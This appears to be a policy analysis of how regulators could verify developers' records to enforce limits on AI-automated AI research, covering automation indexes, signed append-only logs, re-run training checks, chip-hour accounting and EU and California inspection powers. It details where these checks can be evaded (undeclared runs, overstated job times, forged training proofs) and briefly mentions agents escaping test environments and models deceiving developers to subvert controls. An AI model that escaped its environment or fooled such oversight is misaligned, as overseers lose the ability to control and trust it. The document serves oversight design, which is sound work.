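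Training data records can show that an earlier model wrote a million practice problems for its successor, but only if somebody kept the label when teams filtered and mixed the datasets. Text from the web also includes AI writing that nobody ever labelled. Even with perfect labels, it is unclear how training on an earlier model's output should count under a ban on recursive self-improvement. The earlier model shaped its successor's weights without proposing anything about the design, and a person may have planned the whole process. The same is true if the developer uses the earlier model to score the successor's answers during training.

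The finished weights cannot fill these gaps. Hatta lists what jointly determines them: the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers the software draws during the run, the software tools and the hardware. Someone who has only the weights cannot verify that the procedure a developer disclosed produced them. Verifying the procedure would not show who devised it either. If a person had thought of Ana's schedule, the settings file would contain the same three numbers, and the same run on the same hardware could produce the same weights. A model trained on another model's output may pick up its phrasing, which is a clue to where some of the data came from but not to who decided to use it.

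Testing the finished model has a similar limit. Public benchmarks measure what a model can do. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

### Anthropic's attempt to measure AI's share

Anthropic came closest to the reading an inspector would have to do when it published a prototype R&D Automation Index in September 2026, one of three sets of figures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company examined internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and had its own models rate the work on Epoch AI's automation scale. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. None of the work measured had reached the top level, at which, as Mint describes it,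 AI would identify a problem, work out a solution, and build, test and deploy it without a person.

An increase that large probably reflects a real change in how the company works. The exact figure is much less certain, because so much of the work was rated just below "leads". More than 90% of it was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher and none was at the top, so at least 64% must have been at "collaborates", where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. To count as "leads", AI must do "most of the task". If a looser reading of that test moved a quarter of the 64% up a level, the headline figure would rise from 26% to 42%.

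Business Today reports that Anthropic itself points to the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The ratings also depend partly on how staff describe their work, because they are based on Slack messages. Ana's proposal, under her own name, would make the project look more like human work than it was. A message saying that Claude had done the whole thing overnight would have the opposite effect. Rating a sample of the work again from agent transcripts would show how much these descriptions affect the ratings.

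The same publication breaks down Anthropic's computing power by purpose. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used by AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. The breakdown shows that a developer can already produce the kind of figures that a cap on research computing would require.

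### Counting interventions, hours and spending

OpenAI chose a measure that requires less judgement. *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, reports how often people had to step in while agents carried out research tasks, grouped by estimated task length. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An intervention leaves a message in the transcript, so an inspector could count interventions without deciding who led the work.

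The count doesn't distinguish a researcher who spots a flaw in an experiment's logic from one who types "try again". Bodkin and colleagues consider it the closest published proxy for whether staff understand the work, but point out that it doesn't separate people who understand the code from those who only react to its output. The count also leaves out the person who set the task. Ana's agent worked all night without intervention on a goal she had chosen, so even a rate of zero would not establish full RSI.

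Chan and colleagues (2026) proposed a wider set of measures, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* summarises. Some track the research process, including how researchers divide their time. Others describe the organisation, including how it splits research spending between capital and labour. If AI replaces researchers, spending should shift from salaries to computing. Chan and colleagues also suggested asking staff for their views, and examining past defects to see how long they went unnoticed and what review the faulty work had received.

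Unlike project records, accounts and timesheets can't be distorted by the wording of one proposal. But they describe a whole company, and they can change for reasons other than automation. A rise in the price of chips, for example, would shift spending towards capital even if AI did no research. Chan and colleagues accept that no single measure tracks automation perfectly and want to combine several so that their weaknesses offset one another. They would give some figures only to governments or auditors, because they are too sensitive to publish. Staff opinion is probably the weakest measure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from staff surveys.

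Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold on any of these measures at which it would have to stop or slow down, according to Bodkin and colleagues. A legislature would therefore have to set one.

### What outsiders found with access

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 gives some idea of how much outsiders can learn. Its researchers analysed internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of how models were progressing, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating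 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it, according to a summary by Globaia. It also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. These findings can help a regulator decide where to look harder.

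Development records would be much less useful in court. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. McCandlish said, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." METR was studying the pace of a whole company, and an inspector with all the transcripts from one project would have an easier task. Still, Anthropic's own researchers had more access than any outsider and could not determine how much AI was speeding up their work either, which suggests that the company's records don't contain the answer.

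### A log of what AI changed

If existing records don't contain the answer, developers could start keeping one that does. Hatta proposes such a record for a different purpose, in a paper on what could replace copyleft for AI systems that improve themselves. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a program to share its source code. One of the paper's seven requirements is a log of self-modification events. The log would be cryptographically signed and append-only, so the developer could add entries but not edit old ones. Hatta compares it to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

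The log would contain every intermediate checkpoint, every change to the training code that the system generated, and every dataset that it generated or selected for its own use. Developers already save checkpoints but tend to delete many to free up storage. A company that can afford the run could also afford to keep them all. A checkpoint of a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so hourly checkpoints over a 90-day run would need about 4,300 terabytes, or several times that with the extra data needed to resume training from any checkpoint.

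For the entries on code and data, developers would have to start labeling each change with the exact version of the model that produced it and linking the change to the transcript. They would also have to give agents their own accounts. Hatta has in mind a system that modifies itself, so a statute would have to extend the log to any work on a separate successor.

Even then, the log would not fully show what people did. In the invented case, it would include the agent's forty lines of code but not Ana's goal or her colleague's suggestion. If Ana had read the agent's summary and typed the three numbers into the settings file herself, there would be no entry. A missing entry could mean that a person did the work or that nobody logged it. To distinguish the two, developers would also have to record which people set the goal, chose among the agent's proposals, and changed its code before accepting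 it.

Hatta acknowledges that, at 2026 prices, most developers can't realistically be expected to make a trillion-parameter model fully reproducible, so that others could rebuild it exactly. Hatta recommends starting with small models and letting outsiders rebuild only samples of the work. The cost objection applies mainly to repeating the training. Recording which model produced a change takes very little effort when an agent submits the change itself.

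### Which rules the records could support

A waiting period requires the least record-keeping, since software already records the two dates it depends on. Each transcript would also have to identify the exact version of the model, because a product name such as "Claude" can refer to a model finished last week or last year. Requiring a named person to order each large training run is also feasible, since the scheduler already lists the runs. Inspectors could use the same scheduler to check a cap on research computing if each job were honestly labeled with its purpose.

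A ban on building a model without human involvement would be hard to enforce from development records, because records cannot prove that no one discussed the work off the record. Legislators could instead require developers to record a human decision at specified points, such as the choice of design and the start of the full-size training run, and treat a missing record as the breach. Inspectors would then check whether the required records exist. A developer could still have someone sign without thinking, but it could no longer rely on the inspector's inability to prove that no one was involved.

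To check a limit on AI's share of the work, inspectors can estimate that share from the records, but only with a wide margin of error. The estimate could justify a closer inspection but not a conviction. The records are weakest as evidence of whether anybody understood a change, although approval times can help inspectors decide which changes to ask about. Four minutes might be enough to read Ana's forty lines, but if a reviewer approved ten thousand lines in that time, an inspector would have good reason to ask the reviewer to explain them.

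## Proving that the records are complete and unaltered

A developer that had broken the law would have reason to delete an agent's transcript, change the date on a checkpoint or leave a training run out of its files. Ordinary logs offer little protection because the company's administrators can edit them. Cryptography can largely prevent later edits, but entries that were false from the start or never made are harder to detect, and most methods for detecting them are still experimental.

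### Fingerprints lodged in advance

A cryptographic commitment relies on a hash function, a published procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string, or to work back from the string to the file, so the string serves as the file's fingerprint.

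In an invented example, Ana's AI agent spends a night testing training schedules. When the agent finishes, the developer's software adds a random number to the transcript, computes the fingerprint and sends it to the regulator, which records when it arrived. The regulator learns nothing about the contents. With a short record, the random number prevents the regulator from computing the fingerprints of "approved" and "rejected" and seeing which one matches. A year later, an inspector asks for the transcript and computes its fingerprint again. If somebody has deleted the agent's twenty ideas from the transcript, the two fingerprints will differ.

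To protect a whole history, the software chains the fingerprints together. It computes each new one from the new record and the previous fingerprint combined:

- *F*₁ = fingerprint of record 1
- *F*₂ = fingerprint of (record 2 + *F*₁)
- *F*₃ = fingerprint of (record 3 + *F*₂)

Changing record 2 changes *F*₂, which changes *F*₃ and every later fingerprint. The developer could recompute the whole chain, but the result would not match the latest fingerprint the regulator holds. Giving the regulator one fingerprint a day would therefore make the log append-only, meaning the developer could add new records but could not change those already covered by a fingerprint without detection.

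Checking one record in a long chain means recomputing everything that follows it, so large logs use a tree instead. The software combines fingerprints in pairs, then does the same with the results until only one fingerprint, called the root, is left. To prove that a record belongs under the root, the developer supplies one fingerprint for each level of the tree. A log of 100 million transcripts, roughly a week's output at Anthropic by the figures above, has 27 levels, so the proof is under a kilobyte.

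A lodged fingerprint proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not when the developer made it. That works well for a waiting period if the 90-day clock starts when the developer lodges the fingerprint of the finished weights. The developer can't compute the fingerprint until the weights exist, so it can't start the clock early, and lodging the fingerprint late only lengthens the wait. An inspector would still have to establish which weights each research job used and that the log includes every job.

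### False and missing entries

If a manager writes a planning document that falsely credits a person with an AI's idea and lodges it that afternoon, the fingerprint will always match. The chain will also show no gap if the developer never lodges a transcript, since it links only the entries that exist.

A regulator could make this kind of cheating harder by having software lodge each record within seconds of its creation, which would leave little time to invent anything. A developer would then have to make a false record match the job scheduler, the experiment tracker and the transcripts without knowing which of them an inspector would compare. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests using a company's product releases as an outside check on its records, and keeping a cryptographically signed ledger of its code that auditors could examine later. Scher expects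 record-keeping with disclosure on request to be easier to introduce than embedded auditors, but to provide weaker evidence.

The developer could also destroy a record after lodging it. The inspector would know the record had existed but not what was in it, so the law would have to treat failure to produce a lodged record as a breach. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, compares this to financial audits, where refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt.

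### Re-running parts of a training run

An inspector can test the records of a training run more directly, because a training run is a computation that somebody else can repeat. Repeating all of it would cost as much as the original, so Shavit proposed repeating short segments. He adapted a method called proof of learning, which researchers had devised in 2021 to let a model's maker prove ownership of it. The check has five steps:

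1. Before the run, the developer lodges fingerprints of the training code, the settings and the data, including the order in which the model will see the data.
2. During the run, the developer lodges a fingerprint of each checkpoint.
3. Afterwards, the inspector picks some segments at random, a segment being the stretch of training between two checkpoints.
4. The developer hands over the opening checkpoint, code and data for each chosen segment, and the inspector checks them against the fingerprints.
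5. The inspector repeats the training from the opening checkpoint and compares the resulting weights with the closing checkpoint.

If the developer knew in advance which segments the inspector would re-run, it could prepare those honestly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the integrity of training runs, prevents this by choosing the segments with random numbers that become public only after the developer has committed to its checkpoints. A 90-day run with hourly checkpoints has 2,160 segments, and re-running 20 of them takes only 0.9% of the original computing.

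The two sets of weights will rarely match exactly. A chip rounds its results, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With four digits of precision, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs, and the small rounding differences grow as training continues.

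The inspector therefore accepts a match within a tolerance. *SciCheck* divides the distance between the re-run's final weights and the developer's by the distance the weights moved during the re-run. If the weights moved 100 units and the two results are 2 units apart, the error is 2%. To set the limit, the inspector re-runs training segments of its own model and adds a margin to the largest error. If that error is 1.5% and the inspector doubles it, the limit is 3% and the developer passes. The limit has to be high enough that honest developers pass but low enough that a cheat can't hide small changes.

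Better engineering can reduce the tolerance. Hatta describes work by Chen and colleagues, who recorded the random choices made in training, replayed them, and reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes software, released in 2026 by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that makes a frontier model's calculations repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. Exact repetition generally requires the same type of chip and the same software, so the regulator would need to own or borrow hardware like the developer's. This could be difficult with a company such as Google, which designs its own chips.

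Researchers have forged some early proofs of training by producing false histories that passed the checks. Proof of learning was designed to stop an outsider from claiming somebody else's model at a fraction of the cost of training it. A regulator would face a more capable opponent, because a developer that has broken the law knows the true history and may be willing to spend more on disguising it than the original run cost. Shavit left the search for a provably secure method to future work, but noted that inspectors have an advantage because the developer has to commit to its account without knowing every test they will use.

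### Checking the training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces two defences against a false account of the training data. One uses fingerprints of all the data to generate the model's random starting weights and the order of its training data. Changing a single item produces a completely different order, so a developer can't swap in a more respectable dataset afterwards and claim that it produced the model.

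The other defence is a memory test. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the records are accurate, each checkpoint should show the greatest advantage on the data used just before it was saved. Choi and colleagues needed only 1% of the data to detect this pattern, and their tests added about 1.3% to the cost of training. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and examined published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion weights. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but a trillion-weight model is a thousand times larger than the largest they tested.

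The memory test can't reveal data that the developer left out of its records, because the inspector doesn't know what to test for, but re-running the segment where the data was used can. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to one of 18 segments, the memory test did not detect it, but the re-run weights differed noticeably from the reported ones. A modest addition to a few segments would probably go undetected, because the inspector re-runs so few.

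A more serious gap for frontier models is reinforcement learning, the second phase of training. The model produces its own data during training, so the developer can't lodge the data beforehand, and Choi and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't apply. They can extend it to data that arrives in large batches by having the developer lodge each batch before training on it. That might help when one model writes practice problems for another, but it doesn't cover a model learning from its own attempts.

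Inspectors would also be handling the developer's most valuable secrets. To protect them, Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips with no outside connection. The developer loads the files onto it, and the inspector takes away only the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order" between rival states. A national regulator has an easier task, since it can supply chips it trusts and only has to convince the developer that nothing will leak.

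### How many records to check

If a fraction *f* of the records is false and an inspector checks *n* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The total number of records hardly matters when the log is very large.

| Share of records that are false | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
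| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

An inspector needs about 3/*f* checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, where *f* is the fraction of records that are false. Cankaya and colleagues give a similar example for data-centre traffic, in which 3,200 checks would find misreporting of 0.1% with 96% confidence. These figures assume that an inspector always recognises a false record. If inspectors miss half of the false records they check, 300 checks on a log with 1% false entries have a 78% chance of finding one, instead of 95%.

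Sampling works well against routine cheating. A developer that mislabelled thousands of jobs to evade a cap on research computing would very likely be caught. But a developer may need to hide only one decisive run. If that run is one record among 10,000, checking 300 records gives a 3% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires checking 9,500. Re-running has the same problem. Re-running 20 segments gives an 88% chance of detection if a tenth of the run's segments are false, but only 18% if one in a hundred is.

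Inspectors can improve these odds by concentrating on full-size runs. A developer can afford only a few of these, so inspectors could examine part of every one and sample the smaller jobs. This would not catch a run that the developer never logged, because inspectors choose what to examine from the log.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

A training run left out of the records still uses chips, so inspectors who know how many chips a developer has can compare the hours available with the hours its records account for. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose its records cover 65 million, including repairs and idle time. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the unexplained 7 million chip-hours could have supplied about 10²⁵ operations, enough for a training run at the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill.

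A dishonest developer would hide such a hole by overstating how long its declared jobs took, so the inspector also has to judge how many chip-hours each job needed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others, describes three ways to do this. All three rely on other checks, such as re-running segments, to confirm that the declared jobs are genuine.

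The simplest is to assume that the developer ran its jobs efficiently and to treat any extra time as unexplained:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (the chip's maximum operations per hour × the share of that maximum achieved)

A declared run of 10²⁵ operations would take 6.9 million chip-hours if the chips achieved 40% of their maximum speed, but only 5.6 million if they achieved 50%. A developer that claimed 40% but achieved 50% could use the difference for an undeclared run a quarter as large. Baker and colleagues report that chips can achieve anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their maximum, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. Inspectors can narrow this range by comparing the run with similar jobs, though perhaps not by enough to rule out a hidden run.

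Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' electricity use, though the conversion depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the cooling, among other things. Or they could compare the pattern of power use and data traffic over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. Both methods need meters that the developer can't tamper with. One meter per chip would give the best figures, but there are millions of chips. A meter on each server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

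Baker and colleagues therefore consider these methods suitable where a small amount of undeclared computing matters little. That may be acceptable for a limit on large training runs, but not for a ban on research. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had been developed on the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips. Eight chips out of 100,000 would fall within the measurement error, and so would Ana's 200 small training runs.

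### Evidence from chips and cables

Shavit proposes that software built into each chip occasionally copy the part of the model in the chip's memory, at random moments, and store a fingerprint of it on the chip. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match every fingerprint to a declared run.

Checking a sample of chips improves the chance of catching a single hidden run, because a large run leaves traces on hundreds of chips. Shavit estimates that a developer who put an extra 10²⁵ operations into a forbidden run over a year would need about 314 chips to do it. If the developer owned 100,000 chips and each recorded a fingerprint every ten days on average, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the run. If the excess were more than ten times as large, they would need to examine only 60.

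It is difficult to make chips that their owners can't tamper with. Many existing chips lack the necessary features, and security features on high-performance chips have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Software updates generally couldn't fix flaws in the hardware, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

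Cankaya and colleagues instead propose a device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world that would fingerprint all traffic in both directions. The regulator would receive only the fingerprints, but the developer would have to keep the underlying data, and the regulator could later demand any of it. Optical splitters would let both sides watch the device, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The design builds on the "digital perimeters" described in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack and colleagues that also proposed fingerprinting a cluster's traffic.

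Nobody has tested the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and most of the components already exist. But the device would monitor only what leaves the building, and a model could build a successor that begins its own research on the same chips without being sent anywhere. Detecting that would require meters or monitoring of the connections between the chips, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to other work.

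### Authentic records and authorship

Even if all of this worked, authenticated records would prove what a developer computed and when, but not whether a person or an AI came up with it. Re-running the training can't settle that, because the same settings produce the same weights whoever chose them. It also can't reveal false labels on training data. If the records credit human writers with a million practice problems that a model wrote, re-running the training on those problems will still produce the same weights.

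Authentication helps show that AI contributed. If the log contains an agent's transcript and identifies the exact model, an inspector could rerun that model on the same input and check that it produces the twenty ideas, which would be strong evidence. Proving that AI did *not* contribute is much harder, because the inspector would have to account for every conversation staff had with any model, including other companies' models.

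These methods would therefore do much less to help enforce a rule that depends on authorship than to help enforce a waiting period or a limit on the size of training runs.

### What is ready to use

| Method | State in late 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Lodged fingerprints and append-only logs | Usable now | No law requires developers to lodge them |
| Periodic signed statements from staff that the records are complete | Usable now | A determined group can lie |
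| Comparing chip counts with logged hours | Usable now for large discrepancies | The developer may overstate how long jobs took |
| Re-running segments | Tested on small models | Matching hardware, confidentiality and possible forgery |
| Verifying training data | Tested on small models | Reinforcement learning and small additions |
| Precise chip-hour accounts | Needs research | Estimating efficiency and securing the meters |
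| Fingerprints from chips or network cables | Designs, not yet proven in use | Secure hardware and testing by skilled attackers |

Specialists broadly agree about the lower half of the table. Scher wrote in June 2026 that methods for verifying training data needed further research before anyone could apply them, and that methods for checking how chips are used needed significant development. Baker and colleagues expect methods that depend on chips and meters to remain open to evasion until there is substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews much quicker to introduce, but of uncertain reliability.

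It may be worth requiring developers to lodge fingerprints before the other methods are ready. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping programs so that inspectors can examine them once the methods have improved, which might deter a developer that could fool today's checks. If developers started lodging fingerprints and keeping the files in 2027, an inspector in 2030 could examine unaltered records from 2027 with the newer tools. Without fingerprints lodged at the time, the inspector would have only the developer's word that the records were the originals.

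## What governments can already demand to see

A file's fingerprint is useful to a regulator only if the regulator also has a legal right to see the file. Neither the European Union nor the United States has an inspection power designed to establish who or what developed a model. The EU comes closest, because it can demand information from developers and examine a model's code and weights. American states mostly receive reports that developers write themselves, and the federal government relies largely on developers' consent.

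To help enforce a ban, a government's power to demand information would have to cover development records as well as the finished model. It would also have to cover models that a developer uses only internally, since those may do much of the research. The material the developer hands over would have to show what part AI played in the work.

### What the EU can request in writing

The EU's AI Act regulates any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including American developers. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide these models and has had enforcement powers over them since 2 August 2026.

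Each provider must write technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, and keep it up to date. It must cover the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the data, and the computing power and time used for training. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must add details of their safety testing and fine-tuning.

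The developer writes this account itself, so the account can be accurate and still omit AI's role in the work. In the invented case above, Ana's company would have to describe its new training schedule and explain that it was meant to save computing power, but not that an agent proposed the schedule, wrote the code and ran 200 tests. Article 53 also doesn't require the company to keep the agent's transcript. Training data is a partial exception, because providers must publish a summary of it, and the Commission's template for the summary includes a question about whether they used AI-generated data.

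*Article 91* of the EU AI Act goes further. It lets the European Commission demand documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a provider is complying with the Act, and the provider has to supply it. That wording is broad enough to cover agent transcripts, job logs and code history. But the Commission has to connect each request to a duty in the Act, and the Act does not limit how much of the research may be done by AI.

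The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks gives the Commission its best grounds for requesting development records. The EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary and which most of the leading developers have signed, includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when looking for such risks. The Commission could therefore ask for a sample of transcripts to check whether a developer had assessed that ability honestly. It would have more trouble justifying a demand for every transcript from a project to find out who designed the model. Each request must also specify the information required, so officials need to know what a company's records contain before they can request the right ones.

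### What the EU can examine directly

If written answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows the Commission to request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or by other technical means, including access to source code.

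The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, allows evaluators to be given access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. They may also inspect and change the system's internal state while they use it, and they can have every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation.

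The Commission can also make a provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that the provider cannot learn which tests they favour. This would complicate the append-only logs described earlier, because a developer would need to record that the Commission had ordered the gap. Otherwise, a later inspector might suspect the developer of hiding something.

These strong powers over a model would suit a rule like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, which depends on what a system can do. Evaluators could give the model research tasks and measure how well it completes them without help. The powers are less suited to reconstructing how the company made the model. Employee-level access to a model may not include access to Slack, the experiment tracker or the planning documents. The regulation does not specify whether "source code" includes the training software. If it does, evaluators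 could find Ana's forty lines and the three numbers in her settings file, but they could not tell from these that an agent had the idea.

The EU's AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, such as products that a developer builds on its own model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, which govern the models themselves, give it no equivalent powers. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose depend on questioning staff, so the EU could not require them under its rules for models.

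Confidentiality should not prevent the EU from seeing most of this material. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, and the regulation holds outside experts to the same standard. But officials may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, which gives a developer grounds to contest a sweeping request. They must also delete the data once they no longer need it, so any plan to re-examine old records with better tools would depend on the developer keeping the files.

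*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the AI law research institute LawAI, points out that Article 78 also allows the EU to share confidential information with regulators in other countries. The EU and the other country would need an arrangement that guarantees confidentiality. An American agency enforcing a ban might then obtain some information from Brussels that it had no power to demand at home, but only information that the EU had its own reason to collect.

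### Models that stay inside the company

The largest gap in the EU's rules is that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. These are the models most likely to matter under a ban, because a developer could use an internal model that it never sells to design every model that it does sell.

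The Act can arguably be read more broadly. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are "not essential for providing a product or a service" and that do not affect people's rights. If the internal model writes most of the code for a commercial successor, the Commission could argue that it is essential to the product. The developer could reply that its engineers used to build such products without it. LawAI reports another view, that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although enforcement has to wait for the launch. That reading would cover an unreleased successor but not an internal model that the company never means to release.

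The Hugging Face incident raised a similar question. OpenAI said that the main model involved was an internal one "not intended for public release". Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July during the incident, also took part. LawAI argues that the Act applied to the incident because Sol was involved, and that the duty to report relevant information then covered the internal model too. The same reasoning could help an inspector of development records. If a company used an unreleased model to train one that is on the market, it may have to describe the unreleased model to give the Commission a complete answer about the training. No court has decided either point.

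Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, say the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Even on Regnier's reading, a ban would need broader powers, because an internal model that designed its successor efficiently and without attacking anyone would not meet his condition.

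The European Commission gets some early warning of large AI projects. According to its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers must notify it when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. The notice gives an inspector a useful start, but the AI Office does not learn from it what part AI is playing in the development.

### The first requests

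The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

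One set of questions covered safety and security, including how developers used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies were asked to provide the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law.

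It is slightly unclear whether these requests were legally binding. They were titled "Simple request for information", and under the Act's separate rules for AI systems a company may decline to answer a simple request. But Mondaq describes the August requests as legally binding, and the text of Article 91 supports that description. It includes no voluntary form of request and requires the provider to supply what the Commission asks for.

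On Friday 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific follow-up questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were responsible and which incidents had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that her officials were still analysing the companies' answers to the first requests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, a government that demands information can get only what the company's own monitoring caught.

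Officials have not publicly described any question about how much of a model's development AI carried out. The AI Office is following the subject, however. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that on 16 November the office presented a review of technological developments, including the automation of AI research, to the Act's advisory forum. The office could ask developers about AI's share of the work as part of a risk investigation, without a new law.

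Governments may not get access quickly. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the United States issued export control orders, and an EU official told the news agency AFP that this could happen again. A national regulator with authority over the company's headquarters would not face the export control obstacle.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models that companies use internally. Every quarter, large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" and say whether each one involved internal use.

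But the state sees very little of the underlying evidence. LawAI notes that, besides that indication and the date, an incident report needs only a "short and plain" description and an explanation of why the law covers the incident. Three of the four categories of incident require physical harm to have already occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, and only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A model designing its own successor would not by itself fall into any of these categories.

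The quarterly summaries look more promising, but they cover only the assessments that the developer chooses to do. A company that doesn't study how much of its research is done by AI has nothing on that subject to summarise. The law also allows the state to share incident reports with the federal government, but doesn't authorise it to share these summaries. California might therefore hold a document relevant to a federal ban and be unable to give it to the agency enforcing the ban.

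SB 53 does not let California's Office of Emergency Services order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The state's Department of Justice and other agencies could use their general investigative powers to obtain a developer's files if they suspected an offence. LawAI considers these powers insufficient. It recommends that the legislature let the office compel records and testimony and examine the systems involved with help from outside experts. It also wants developers to be required to preserve evidence of an incident for five years, and quarterly reports to cover risks from automated AI research, including research with internal models. In Executive Order N-9-26, the governor asked officials to recommend changes to the law, so some of these ideas could become bills in 2027.

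California's other recent acts focus more on private oversight. SB 813 covers independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 covers the auditors who examine them. Enforcing a ban would require qualified outsiders to read developers' records, and these laws may help create a supply of them, but the power to make developers open their records is a separate matter.

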